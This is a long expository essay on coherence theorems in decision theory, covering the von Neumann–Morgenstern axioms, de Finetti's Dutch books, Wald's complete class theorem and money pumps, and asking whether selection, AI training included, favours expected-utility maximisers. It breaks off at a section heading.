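# Coherence Theorems and Dutch-Book Arguments: Does Selection Favour Expected-Utility Maximisers?

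## The argument from betting losses to expected utility

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose choices break certain consistency rules will accept bets or trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments since the 1920s, mainly to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. In the past two decades, some AI safety researchers have also used them to predict how agents will behave. They reason that evolution, markets and the training of AI systems all tend to eliminate agents that incur losses, so the agents that survive should act as if they maximise expected utility.

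The usual illustration is a traveller in the San Francisco Bay Area who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, credits the example to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Starting in San Jose, the traveller pays for a taxi to San Francisco, then one to Oakland, then one back to San Jose. If each ride costs $30, the traveller is back in San Jose, $90 poorer and willing to repeat the trip. In Omohundro's own version, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the traveller goes by car from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back, wasting time and energy instead of money on fares.

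The taxi rides are a mistake because the traveller would rather have the $90 than not, and could have kept it by staying put. Any of the six strict orders of preference over the three cities would end the loop, so the criticism doesn't depend on which city the traveller likes best. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) makes the same point about pizza toppings, objecting to going in circles without judging which topping is best.

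Decision theorists call what the traveller does a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A strategy can be dominated even when the agent's trades don't obviously go in a circle. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. Whatever an orange is worth to her, she has lost three apples, because she gave four apples for each orange she bought and got only two and three apples for the oranges she traded back.

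### The four axioms and the theorem

The formal theory starts from a single relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but not the other way round, and is indifferent if the relation holds in both directions. The agent compares lotteries, which are sets of outcomes, each with a probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson treats an outcome as a description of everything in the world that the agent cares about, so "San Jose with $90" and "San Jose without the $90" are different outcomes.

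A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit this formula. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four axioms.

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
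2. Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
3. Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
4. Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that nothing can outweigh a small enough chance of it.

The taxi passenger violates transitivity. Independence requires someone who prefers tea to coffee to also prefer "tea if the coin lands heads, cocoa if tails" to "coffee if heads, cocoa if tails", since the cocoa is common to both. Someone violates continuity if they would like an extra dollar but would refuse it at any risk of death, even one in a trillion trillion. Completeness is the most disputed of the four axioms, because an agent may have no settled ranking of two very different goods and yet not regard them as equal.

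By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L₁ and L₂, the agent ranks L₁ at least as high as L₂ exactly when EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂). An expected-utility maximiser here is any agent whose choices fit such a function.

A single standard gamble is enough to measure a utility. Suppose a second traveller ranks Oakland first, San Francisco second and San Jose last. We assign Oakland a utility of 1 and San Jose a utility of 0, then offer the traveller a choice between San Francisco for certain and a lottery that gives Oakland with probability p and San Jose otherwise. Continuity guarantees that the traveller takes the lottery when p is close enough to 1 and San Francisco when p is close enough to 0. At some probability in between, the traveller is indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, the utility of San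 Francisco is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That number determines the traveller's preferences in choices not yet faced. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of San Francisco or San Jose, and another gives a 30% chance of Oakland and a 70% chance of San Jose. The formula assigns 0.35 to the first and 0.30 to the second, so the traveller must prefer the first. San Francisco is as good to this traveller as a 70% chance of Oakland, and the axioms together allow swapping one for the other inside a larger lottery. The swap turns the even chance of San Francisco into a 35% chance of Oakland, which is better than a 30% chance.

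The general proof repeats this move, replacing each outcome in a lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, until the whole lottery reduces to one such gamble. The probability of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. The converse, that expected-utility maximisers satisfy all four axioms, is easier to prove. The first two axioms hold because any two numbers can be compared and their ordering is transitive. The other two hold because a probability-weighted average changes smoothly and in proportion as the probabilities change. So if an agent's preferences break even one axiom, no utility function exists whose expected value represents them.

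### What the utility function does and does not describe

The utilities of 0 and 1 in the traveller's case were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of the choices, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, and they represent preferences between gambles.

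The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two things called utility. One ranks outcomes that are certain, and any numbers in the right order will do. The other, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, also encodes attitudes to risk. Neither has to measure how much the agent enjoys each outcome. A traveller who likes San Francisco almost as little as San Jose, but who hates taking chances, might still answer 0.7. So the theorem does not imply that a consistent agent averages its feelings across possible futures.

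An agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser without calculating anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a utility function represents an agent's preferences when the ranking by expected utility matches the ranking by preference. Many different mechanisms could produce the same ranking. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose Robert approves every purchase that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every one above $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000, or equally well at $590,000. Robert may find putting a price on life repugnant and never think of a figure. He may just rearrange the purchases until he can find no way to save more lives.

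Omohundro has at times claimed more. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), given in March 2008, he argued that a self-improving AI would need an explicit internal statement of its utility function to keep later modifications from corrupting its goals. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about self-modification, and the theorem provides no support for it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, as at a roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. He began with preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts, such as which horse will win a race, and proved that if those preferences obey a longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a set of probabilities. Roughly, an agent that would rather bet on one horse than another for the same prize counts as thinking that horse more likely to win.

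### From loss to selection

Both theorems connect a list of axioms to a way of representing preferences, and neither involves losses. An agent that violates independence has no expected-utility representation, but it doesn't follow that the violation will ever cause the agent to lose anything.

Popular accounts often conflate the two. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro said the basic content of the expected utility theorem is that an agent which does not act as a maximiser is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit. He was more careful at the Singularity Summit a few weeks earlier, where he said that von Neumann, Savage and their successors had started from axioms, and that he had reworked their arguments to start from "vulnerabilities", his word for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own perspective. He had a good reason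 for this change. We can't assume that a system which evolved in some complicated way will respect a list of axioms, but if violating them wastes its resources, then it, or whatever shaped it, has a reason to change. This argument requires showing that violating each axiom wastes resources, and the taxi story shows this only for circular preferences.

With that gap in view, the selection argument runs as follows.

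1. An agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Selection processes such as evolution, market competition and training remove agents that follow dominated strategies, or alter them until they stop.
3. So the agents that remain after enough selection satisfy the axioms, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they act as expected-utility maximisers.

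The argument uses the theorem only in its last step, where the theorem is beyond dispute. The opening premise rests on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose whatever happens, and money pumps, which are sequences of trades like the taxi rides. Both depend on assumptions about what the agent knows, how it plans and what others can offer it. The premise about selection is a factual claim, and the losses that matter to the agent may not be the ones that affect selection. Whether a strategy is dominated depends on the agent's own preferences, while selection depends on offspring in evolution, money in a market and some score in a training process. A traveller who wastes $90 also does worse by the market's measure, but selection may not stop an agent from wasting something that only it cares about. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) concluded that the version of this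 argument about advanced AI fails, though in a way that is informative about how to model such systems.

### A norm and a prediction

Philosophers have mostly wanted a different conclusion from the same materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field's main question as what criteria an agent's attitudes should satisfy, whatever its circumstances, and calls the answer a minimal account of rationality. Gustafsson's book is a contribution to that project. He argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and his method is to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks one of them would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what it was going to face. (For continuity he finds only something close to such an argument.)

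For this normative claim to hold, the loss only has to occur "in some possible situation", because the claim is about the structure of the preferences, which is defective even if nobody ever exploits it. For the predictive claim to hold, the situation must actually arise, often enough and with large enough losses for selection to act on it. In Omohundro's account, evolution pushes towards rationality only in situations that actually occur. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, he said, males that ignored them would have outbred males like this one. It had not, so the weakness survived.

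Different evidence also bears on the norm and the prediction. If people reliably violate independence in experiments, a philosopher can reply that people are reliably irrational and the norm stands. But the same result counts against the claim that selection produces expected-utility maximisers, since people are a product of selection. Omohundro's response was that human irrationality shows up "always in situations that didn't occur much during our evolution". He offered no data for the "always", and without an independent way of telling which situations were common, this response could be used to explain away any violation. The prediction could also be true where the norm doesn't apply, since a population of bacteria might behave as though it maximised some quantity while having no preferences for rationality to govern.

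### How the idea developed

The link between consistency and betting losses is older than the utility theorem. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued in a 1926 essay that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could be led into bets that lose whatever happens. He also sketched how to recover both beliefs and utilities from a person's choices. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the betting result independently a few years later. Both men were writing about what makes beliefs consistent and did not try to predict which believers would prosper.

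Von Neumann and Morgenstern came to utility through game theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they needed payoffs that players could average when choosing moves at random, and their axioms showed when such numbers exist. A decade later, Savage combined this work with Ramsey's and de Finetti's. The first money-pump argument dates from 1955. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces it to the philosopher Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and a co-author. Economists later built much of their discipline on the maximising agent, which they sometimes call "Homo economicus". Omohundro found the name ironic because the model describes people so poorly.

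Omohundro thought expected-utility theory would describe machines better than it describes humans. His paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) holds that self-improvement drives AI systems towards the design implied by von Neumann's economics. His 2008 talk adds an argument from selection: in markets, rivals have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and take its money, and in nature competing species do something similar. But he said that markets and evolution put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. He thought foresight would take an AI the rest of the way, since a system able to inspect its own design could look for every weakness it might have and fix those that didn't require too many resources. His strongest conclusion therefore rests on deliberate self-repair rather than on selection alone.

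Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, written for Arbital, brought the idea to a wider audience and put it in terms of what an observer would see. He grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But if a powerful AI makes no mistakes that humans can detect, he argues, humans will do best to think of it as having consistent preferences, because they won't be able to see any inconsistencies that remain. Arbital adds a selection argument, that whatever process made the AI so capable will also have removed its visible self-defeating habits. This thesis is weaker than Omohundro's and harder to refute, since it concerns how the AI appears to less capable observers.

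In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth defines a selection theorem as any result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. He counts coherence and Dutch-book theorems among the existing examples. A selection theorem need not mention selection. It may show only that one strategy dominates another, in which case Wentworth expects the better strategy to be selected, "all else equal". He also thought the existing theorems made the wrong assumptions for real-world agents, and he proposed a research programme to replace them with better ones.

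## Bets taken together: Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It uses these probabilities as prices, so it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets. Exactly one pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 to collect $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

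The two tickets make up a Dutch book. The bookmaker only needs to know the agent's prices, not forecast the weather better than the agent does. An agent that assigned each event a probability of 0.4 would also be sure to lose, because the bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect $1.

It is easy to see that the numbers for two events ought to add up to 1, but the fault may be much harder to spot when there are dozens of overlapping events. Bruno de Finetti's theorem identifies exactly which sets of prices a bookmaker can exploit in this way.

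### De Finetti's theorem

The agent assigns probabilities c = (c₁, …, cₙ) to a finite list of events E₁, …, Eₙ. A world is a logically possible way for the events to turn out, written as a row with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. In the example, the events are rain and no rain, the only worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent's probabilities are (0.6, 0.6).

The bookmaker chooses a stake sᵢ for each event, positive if the agent is to buy a ticket and negative if it is to sell one. The agent pays sᵢcᵢ and receives sᵢ if the event happens. Its net gain in world w is

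s₁(w₁ − c₁) + … + sₙ(wₙ − cₙ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative in every world.

By de Finetti's theorem, such stakes exist if and only if the agent's numbers fit no probability distribution over the worlds. The numbers fit a distribution when the worlds can be given non-negative weights that add up to 1, with each cᵢ equal to the total weight of the worlds where Eᵢ happens. De Finetti called numbers that fit "coherent". Andrews and Sarkar (2026) state and prove the theorem in this form in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Their proof also gives the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked, which they use to measure incoherence in models' forecasts.

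*Bayesian epistemology II*, a set of lecture notes (Pettigrew 2012), gives a geometrical proof. Each world is a point in n-dimensional space, and the coherent sets of probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of those points. Together they fill a flat-sided shape with worlds at its corners, called the convex hull. In the rain example this shape is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.6) lies off it.

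Suppose c lies outside the hull. Let q be the point of the hull nearest to c, and let the bookmaker's stakes be s = c − q. In world w, the tickets pay s·w = s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ.

1. In every world, s·w is at most s·q. If some world had a larger value, then moving a little way from q towards it would stay inside the hull and come closer to c, but q is already the nearest point.
2. The price of the tickets, s·c, is greater than s·q. The difference is the squared distance from q to c, which is positive.

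So the price exceeds the payout in every world. A flat surface at right angles to the line from q to c separates the agent's probabilities from all the worlds. Mathematicians call it a separating hyperplane. In the rain example, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), so the stakes are 10 cents on each event. The agent pays 12 cents and gets back 10. Multiplying the stakes by ten gives the original loss of 20 cents.

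The result depends on which worlds are considered. Fermat's Last Theorem is true in every logically possible world, so an agent that gives it a probability of 0.9 is incoherent, though it may have handled its evidence well. A bookmaker who knows of the proof can buy a ticket from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1, so the agent loses 10 cents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew has proposed counting only losses that occur in every world the agent itself regards as possible. That is a sensible limit on what to call irrational, but it does not prevent the agent's loss.

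### Why the argument needs a converse

The other half of the theorem is that coherent probabilities admit no Dutch book. If c is a weighted average of the worlds, then the agent's net gain, averaged over the worlds with the same weights, is zero, so the agent can't lose money in every world. Kemeny and Lehman published independent proofs in 1955.

Without this half, the argument would give no reason to be coherent, because bookmakers might also be able to guarantee a profit from coherent agents. The guarantee against a sure loss covers only a finite set of bets, all made at the agent's prices at one time.

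The converse theorem also rules out only sure loss. An agent that is certain of rain will pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. It can lose the dollar and can't gain anything, so buying the ticket is dominated, even though the agent is coherent. Pettigrew's blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a stronger converse that excludes this case, but it holds only if the agent assigns every world a positive probability.

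Incoherent prices make a sure gain possible as well as a sure loss. If the bookmaker buys the two rain tickets at 60 cents each instead of selling them, the agent collects $1.20 and pays out $1. This allows a parody of the Dutch-book argument, concluding that one ought to be incoherent, which the philosopher Alan Hájek called the "Czech Book" argument. He answered it by changing the premise so that agents accept bets that look favourable as well as bets that look exactly fair. A coherent agent that gives rain a probability of 0.5 would then buy both tickets at 40 cents each, for a sure gain of 20 cents. Under this premise, coherent agents can also make sure gains, but only incoherent agents are exposed to sure losses.

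Coherence is also different from accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, but would soon be bankrupt.

Even a milder error can steadily cost a coherent agent money. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.6 or 0.7, and an agent gives heads a probability of 0.5. Nobody can make a Dutch book against it on one toss. But if it sells tickets that pay $1 on heads for 50 cents each, it loses 10 or 20 cents per ticket on average. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves a general result by replacing the worlds at the corners of the hull with the possible chances. An agent whose probabilities lie outside the new hull will pay more for some set of bets than the set is worth on average, whichever of the possible chances are true. If selection works on accumulated wealth, this slow loss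 can matter more than an occasional sure loss of a few cents.

### A book against a planned change of belief

The bets so far all take place at one time. A second kind of Dutch book exploits an agent's plan for changing its probabilities as it learns. Under the standard rule, conditionalisation, an agent that learns E and nothing more should set its new probability for H equal to its old conditional probability, P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E). The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to do anything else, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

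Suppose the agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and gives H a probability of 0.6 conditional on E. But it plans to give H a probability of only 0.5 if it learns E. The bookmaker proceeds as follows.

1. Before anyone knows whether E is true, the bookmaker sells the agent a conditional bet on H for 60 cents. The bet pays $1 if E and H are both true, pays nothing if E is true and H is false, and refunds the 60 cents if E is false. Since the agent's conditional probability is 0.6, this price is fair by its lights.
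2. At the same time the bookmaker sells it a side bet that pays 10 cents if E is true. At a probability of 0.5, the fair price is 5 cents.
3. If E turns out to be true, the conditional bet has become a plain ticket worth $1 if H is true. The agent now gives H a probability of 0.5, so it sells the ticket back for 50 cents.

| | E is false | E is true |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on H | 60 cents paid, 60 refunded | −60 cents |
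| Side bet on E | −5 cents | +5 cents |
| Sale of the ticket on H | no sale | +50 cents |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

H doesn't appear in the table because the agent no longer holds the ticket when the truth about H comes out. The agent has bought at 60 cents and sold at 50, and the side bet spreads that loss evenly over the two cases. If it planned to raise its probability above 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every bet. The converse holds here too. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that an agent that plans to conditionalise is safe from books of this type.

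The geometry is the same as before, with the agent's planned future beliefs at the corners in place of the worlds. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) proves that an agent's present probabilities are safe from this kind of exploitation exactly when they are a weighted average of the probabilities it plans to adopt. In the example, the agent's present probabilities for "E and H", "E without H" and "not E" are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. It plans to move to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 if E is true, and to 0, 0 and 1 if E is false. Any weighted average of the two plans gives the first two possibilities equal probabilities, but the agent now gives them 0.3 and 0.2, so it can be exploited.

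This argument applies to an agent that plans to break the rule, and may not work against one that breaks it unpredictably. The bookmaker has to know in advance which way the agent will deviate to choose which side of the first bet to take. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if an agent has no fixed plan and ends up with some unexpected new probability, no strategy guarantees the bookmaker a profit.

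The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that when they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit an agent for following the rule. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left, middle or right door, and an assistant will truthfully announce either "left or middle" or "middle or right". After either announcement, an agent that conditionalises on what was said raises its probability for the middle door from one third to one half. A bookmaker can therefore buy a $1 ticket on the middle door from the agent for 33 cents before the announcement and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards. The agent could have avoided this by conditionalising on the fact that the assistant made that announcement, because the assistant makes only one, so these pieces of evidence don't overlap.

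Some agents are vulnerable to a sure loss over time even though nothing is wrong with their present beliefs. David Christensen imagined someone who has just taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly. He would be foolish to defer to that future opinion now, but a bookmaker who trades with him before and after the drug takes effect can guarantee a profit. Philosophers cite the case to show that vulnerability over time isn't always irrational. For predicting selection, however, the loss matters whether or not the agent is irrational.

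### Wald's complete class theorem

A Dutch book argument starts with an agent's probabilities and looks for bets that lose. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked in the opposite direction, from losses to probabilities. One of his examples was a buyer who has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of them. The better decision depends on the proportion of defective items in the whole batch, which the buyer doesn't know.

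In Wald's framework, the unknown fact is the state. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation, and it may involve tossing a coin. The rule's risk in a given state is its average loss when that state is the true one. One rule is better than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule is better. A Bayes rule is one that minimises the average of its risks for some set of probabilities on the states, which statisticians call a prior:

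π₁R(state 1) + π₂R(state 2) + … + πₖR(state k).

The theorem concerns the risk set, which contains one point for each available rule. The point's coordinates are the rule's risks in each state. The standard textbook version of the theorem has four hypotheses.

1. There are finitely many states.
2. The agent may randomise among its rules, which makes the risk set convex.
3. The risk set is bounded from below, meaning that a single floor lies under all the risks.
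4. The risk set is closed from below, meaning that it contains its own lower boundary. Without this condition there could be an endless series of better and better rules with no best one.

Under these conditions the Bayes rules form a complete class, which means that for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it is better. In particular, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, had announced a slightly weaker result, that for any rule outside the class some Bayes rule is at least as good in every state. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, relaxed the third condition so that the risk set only needs some lower boundary. He also noted that the claim about admissible rules holds without the third and fourth conditions.

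Consider a problem with two states, three actions and nothing to observe.

| Action | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss between the first and second | 2 | 2 |

The first and second actions are each worse than the third in one state, so neither is better than it. But tossing a fair coin between them gives an average loss of 2 in both states, which is less than the third action's loss of 3. The theorem therefore implies that some Bayes rule is better than the third action. No prior makes the third action optimal. If state 1 has probability p, the first action has an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and the second 4p. The smaller of these is never more than 2, and the third action always has a loss of 3.

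If the third action's loss were 1.5 in each state instead, the coin toss would no longer beat it, and it would be the best action whenever p was between 0.375 and 0.625. An agent that took it would be acting as if its probability for state 1 were in that range, even if it had never thought about probabilities.

The general proof uses another separating hyperplane. If a rule is admissible, no point of the risk set is lower than it in every state. A hyperplane can therefore pass through the rule's point with the whole risk set on or above it, and the tilt of that hyperplane gives the prior. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of course notes from Simon Fraser University, illustrates this with a commuter who doesn't know the weather. Cycling has a loss of 8 in rain and 0 in sun, public transport 5 and 2, driving 3 and 5, and staying at home 25 in either. The commuter should cycle if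 the chance of sun is 90%, take public transport at even odds, and drive if the chance of rain is 90%, but should not stay at home whatever the odds.

A rule that minimises expected loss for a prior with no zeros is always admissible, but a Bayes rule whose prior gives some state zero probability may not be. For example, an agent certain of state 1 is indifferent between losses of (1, 0) and (1, 5), even though the first pair dominates the second. The same indifference let the agent certain of rain pay a dollar for its ticket.

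When the agent can observe something before acting, the theorem also bears on updating. A rule's expected loss is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and the agent can minimise each term separately. Within each term, a state's weight is its prior probability times the probability of the observation in that state, which is proportional to the state's probability given the observation. So the rule that minimises expected loss chooses the action that an agent would choose after conditionalising. This argument does not require a bookmaker who trades with the agent both before and after the observation.

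The coin toss brings in an assumption about risk. On any one occasion it leads to a loss of 0 or 4, never 2. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 4 might sensibly take the third action and lose 3 for certain. Wald's defenders can reply that bankruptcy is then a much larger loss than 4, so the table should show a larger number. The reply is fair, but it assumes that losses are already measured on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, which has the agent's attitude to risk built in. The theorem extends expected-utility reasoning from known odds to unknown ones, so an agent that doesn't already reason this way about a coin toss has no reason to accept that the mixture is better.

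### Must the agent take the bets?

Dutch book arguments need premises about behaviour as well as mathematics. Pettigrew separates two such premises. The first is that an agent with probability r for an event should regard r dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The second, which he calls the package principle, is that an agent that regards a price as fair for each of two bets should regard the sum of those prices as fair for both together.

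The first premise treats the value of money as proportional to its amount. Someone with only $60 left might think rain 60% likely and still refuse to spend it all on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. De Finetti's solution was to keep the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed a problem with small stakes, a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Money may be a good enough measure of value for stakes in between, but then a Dutch book can cause only moderate losses at a time.

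An agent can also decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this with situations in which the agent must post prices and an opponent picks the side and size of each bet. If the opponent also plays to win, incoherent prices lead to actual losses. A dealer who must quote prices to anyone who asks is in roughly that position, but most people, animals and machines are not.

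The premise that price equals probability also assumes part of the conclusion. The philosopher Brian Hedden observed that the usual way of calculating a fair price takes the probability of losing to be one minus the probability of winning. The agent in the rain example instead gives a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain. If it used both numbers to assess a 60-cent ticket on rain, it would see a 0.6 probability of gaining 40 cents and a 0.6 probability of losing 60 cents. It would refuse the ticket, because 24 cents minus 36 cents is a loss of 12 cents. By the same calculation, its break-even price for each ticket is 50 cents. At that price it would buy both tickets for $1, collect $1 and lose nothing. A process that selects against losing bets would therefore not select against this agent, because its prices are coherent even though its beliefs are not.

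Frederic Schick attacked the package principle in 1986. Armendt (1993), who defends the Dutch book argument, illustrates the problem with an example in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. Suppose I have $2. The bus home costs $1, but I would rather take a cab, which costs $6. I would risk $1 on a die landing on six to win $6, since if I lose I can still take the bus. I would also accept the same bet on five on its own. But I wouldn't accept both bets, because if I lost both I would have to walk home.

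Let V stand for the value of a bet to the agent, and let p and q be events that can't both happen. The argument needs two equalities:

V(bet on p) + V(bet on q) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "p or q").

The second is hard to deny, because holding both bets pays the same as holding the single bet on "p or q" in every case. Schick objects to the first, because consistency alone does not require the value of a package to equal the sum of the values of its parts.

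In the rain example, an agent that has bought the ticket on rain for 60 cents can notice that adding the other ticket would give it exactly $1 whatever happens. The second ticket is then worth only 40 cents to it, so it turns down the offer at 60 and avoids the loss by keeping track of what it holds. Armendt regards this version as beside the point, because the argument is about beliefs held at one moment, and a bettor may properly revise prices as its holdings change. This is a reasonable defence of the norm, but it weakens the prediction considerably, since real bets usually come one after another and an agent that checks its holdings may lose nothing.

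One reply to Schick is to pay the bets in units of utility instead of dollars, so that the payoff already includes the misery of the walk home. Expected utilities add up across bets, which restores the first equality. But they add up because the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and a critic of additivity can reject one of those axioms. Armendt acknowledges the difficulty and quotes Richard Jeffrey's remark about an axiom of his own theory: "The axiom is there because we need it." If the argument is supposed to show that agents will come to maximise expected utility, it can't assume that they already do.

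Armendt's own reply avoids utility theory. The natural reason to value two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values is that losing both would be disproportionately bad. But then losing a single bet at double the stake should be disproportionately bad too, and the odds an agent accepts should change with the size of the stake. Armendt thinks that our caution may depend on how much is at stake, but our beliefs don't. So he sees the objection as a rejection of using odds to represent belief at all, rather than as exposing a fallacy in the argument. He admits that his reply covers only cases where bets are valued at less together than separately. People sometimes pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks, and his point about stakes doesn't explain why that would be wrong.

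The most popular reply among philosophers is that the argument doesn't need a bookmaker. Skyrms and Armendt, following a remark of Ramsey's, treat the sure loss as a dramatic illustration of a fault the agent already has. The incoherent agent values the same thing differently under two descriptions, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". On this reading, it doesn't matter that clever bookmakers are rare or that the agent could refuse to bet.

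This reply has force as a defence of the norm, but the prediction about selection still requires actual losses. The philosophical case isn't settled either. In *The Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), Pettigrew concludes that two objections require a complete redesign of the arguments, and he discusses another that he has no response to.

### Beliefs, losses and preferences

Dutch books constrain an agent's probabilities, or at least the prices it bets at. They don't limit what the agent wants, so the taxi passenger who keeps circling the Bay Area can still have coherent beliefs.

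Wald's theorem doesn't constrain preferences between outcomes either, because it takes them as given. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950) supposes that in each state, for any two decisions, either one is preferred to the other or neither is. It then represents the consequences by numerical losses, so the agent already has a complete and transitive ranking of what can happen to it in each state. A table of losses can't describe the taxi passenger's circular preferences, because three numbers can't each be smaller than the next in a circle. It also can't describe an agent that can't rank two outcomes but doesn't regard them as equally good.

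Some writers on AI safety count both results as coherence theorems, while others dispute the name because the results assume an agent with settled utilities. The results give such an agent strong reasons to act on a single set of probabilities, but they give an agent without settled utilities no reason to acquire them.

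## Trades made in sequence: money pumps for transitivity and independence

Money pumps might supply such a reason, since they exploit an agent's preferences rather than its beliefs. The trades come one after another, so whether the agent loses depends partly on how it thinks about future offers.

Decision theorists draw a series of offers as a decision tree. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, and a lottery or some other event determines the branch at a chance node. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it could reach while following the plan.

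The traveller in the taxi story prefers San Jose (A) to Oakland (B), Oakland to San Francisco (C), and San Francisco to San Jose. In the ordinary money pump, as *Money-Pump Arguments* describes it, the agent pays only for the last trade. A driver in San Jose makes up to three offers, stopping if the traveller refuses one.

1. A free ride to San Francisco.
2. A free ride from there to Oakland.
3. A ride from Oakland back to San Jose for $30.

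Suppose the traveller would pay $30 to be in San Jose rather than Oakland. A traveller who prefers San Jose at all should be willing to pay something for it, even if only a cent.

A myopic agent treats each offer as the only choice it will ever make. A myopic traveller accepts all three offers and ends up back in San Jose, $30 poorer.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, a method known as backward induction. The traveller would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up in San Jose at a cost of $30. The traveller prefers San Francisco to that, and so would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up in San Francisco, which the traveller prefers to San Jose. The traveller takes that one free ride and then stops.

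A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at a node where it would otherwise prefer to do something else. A resolute traveller could plan to ride as far as Oakland and then refuse the third offer, even though by then it would prefer to pay to return to San Jose. An agent is called "naive" if it picks a good plan without asking whether it will carry it out. A naive traveller might make the same plan, but after reaching Oakland it would pay to return to San Jose.

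Gustafsson does not find the ordinary pump convincing. Anyone can lose to a trader who knows more than they do, so he requires the agent to know the whole decision tree in advance, and such an agent can use foresight to avoid the loss. The ordinary pump matters more for predictions about selection, since many agents don't anticipate the next offer.

### A pump for agents with foresight

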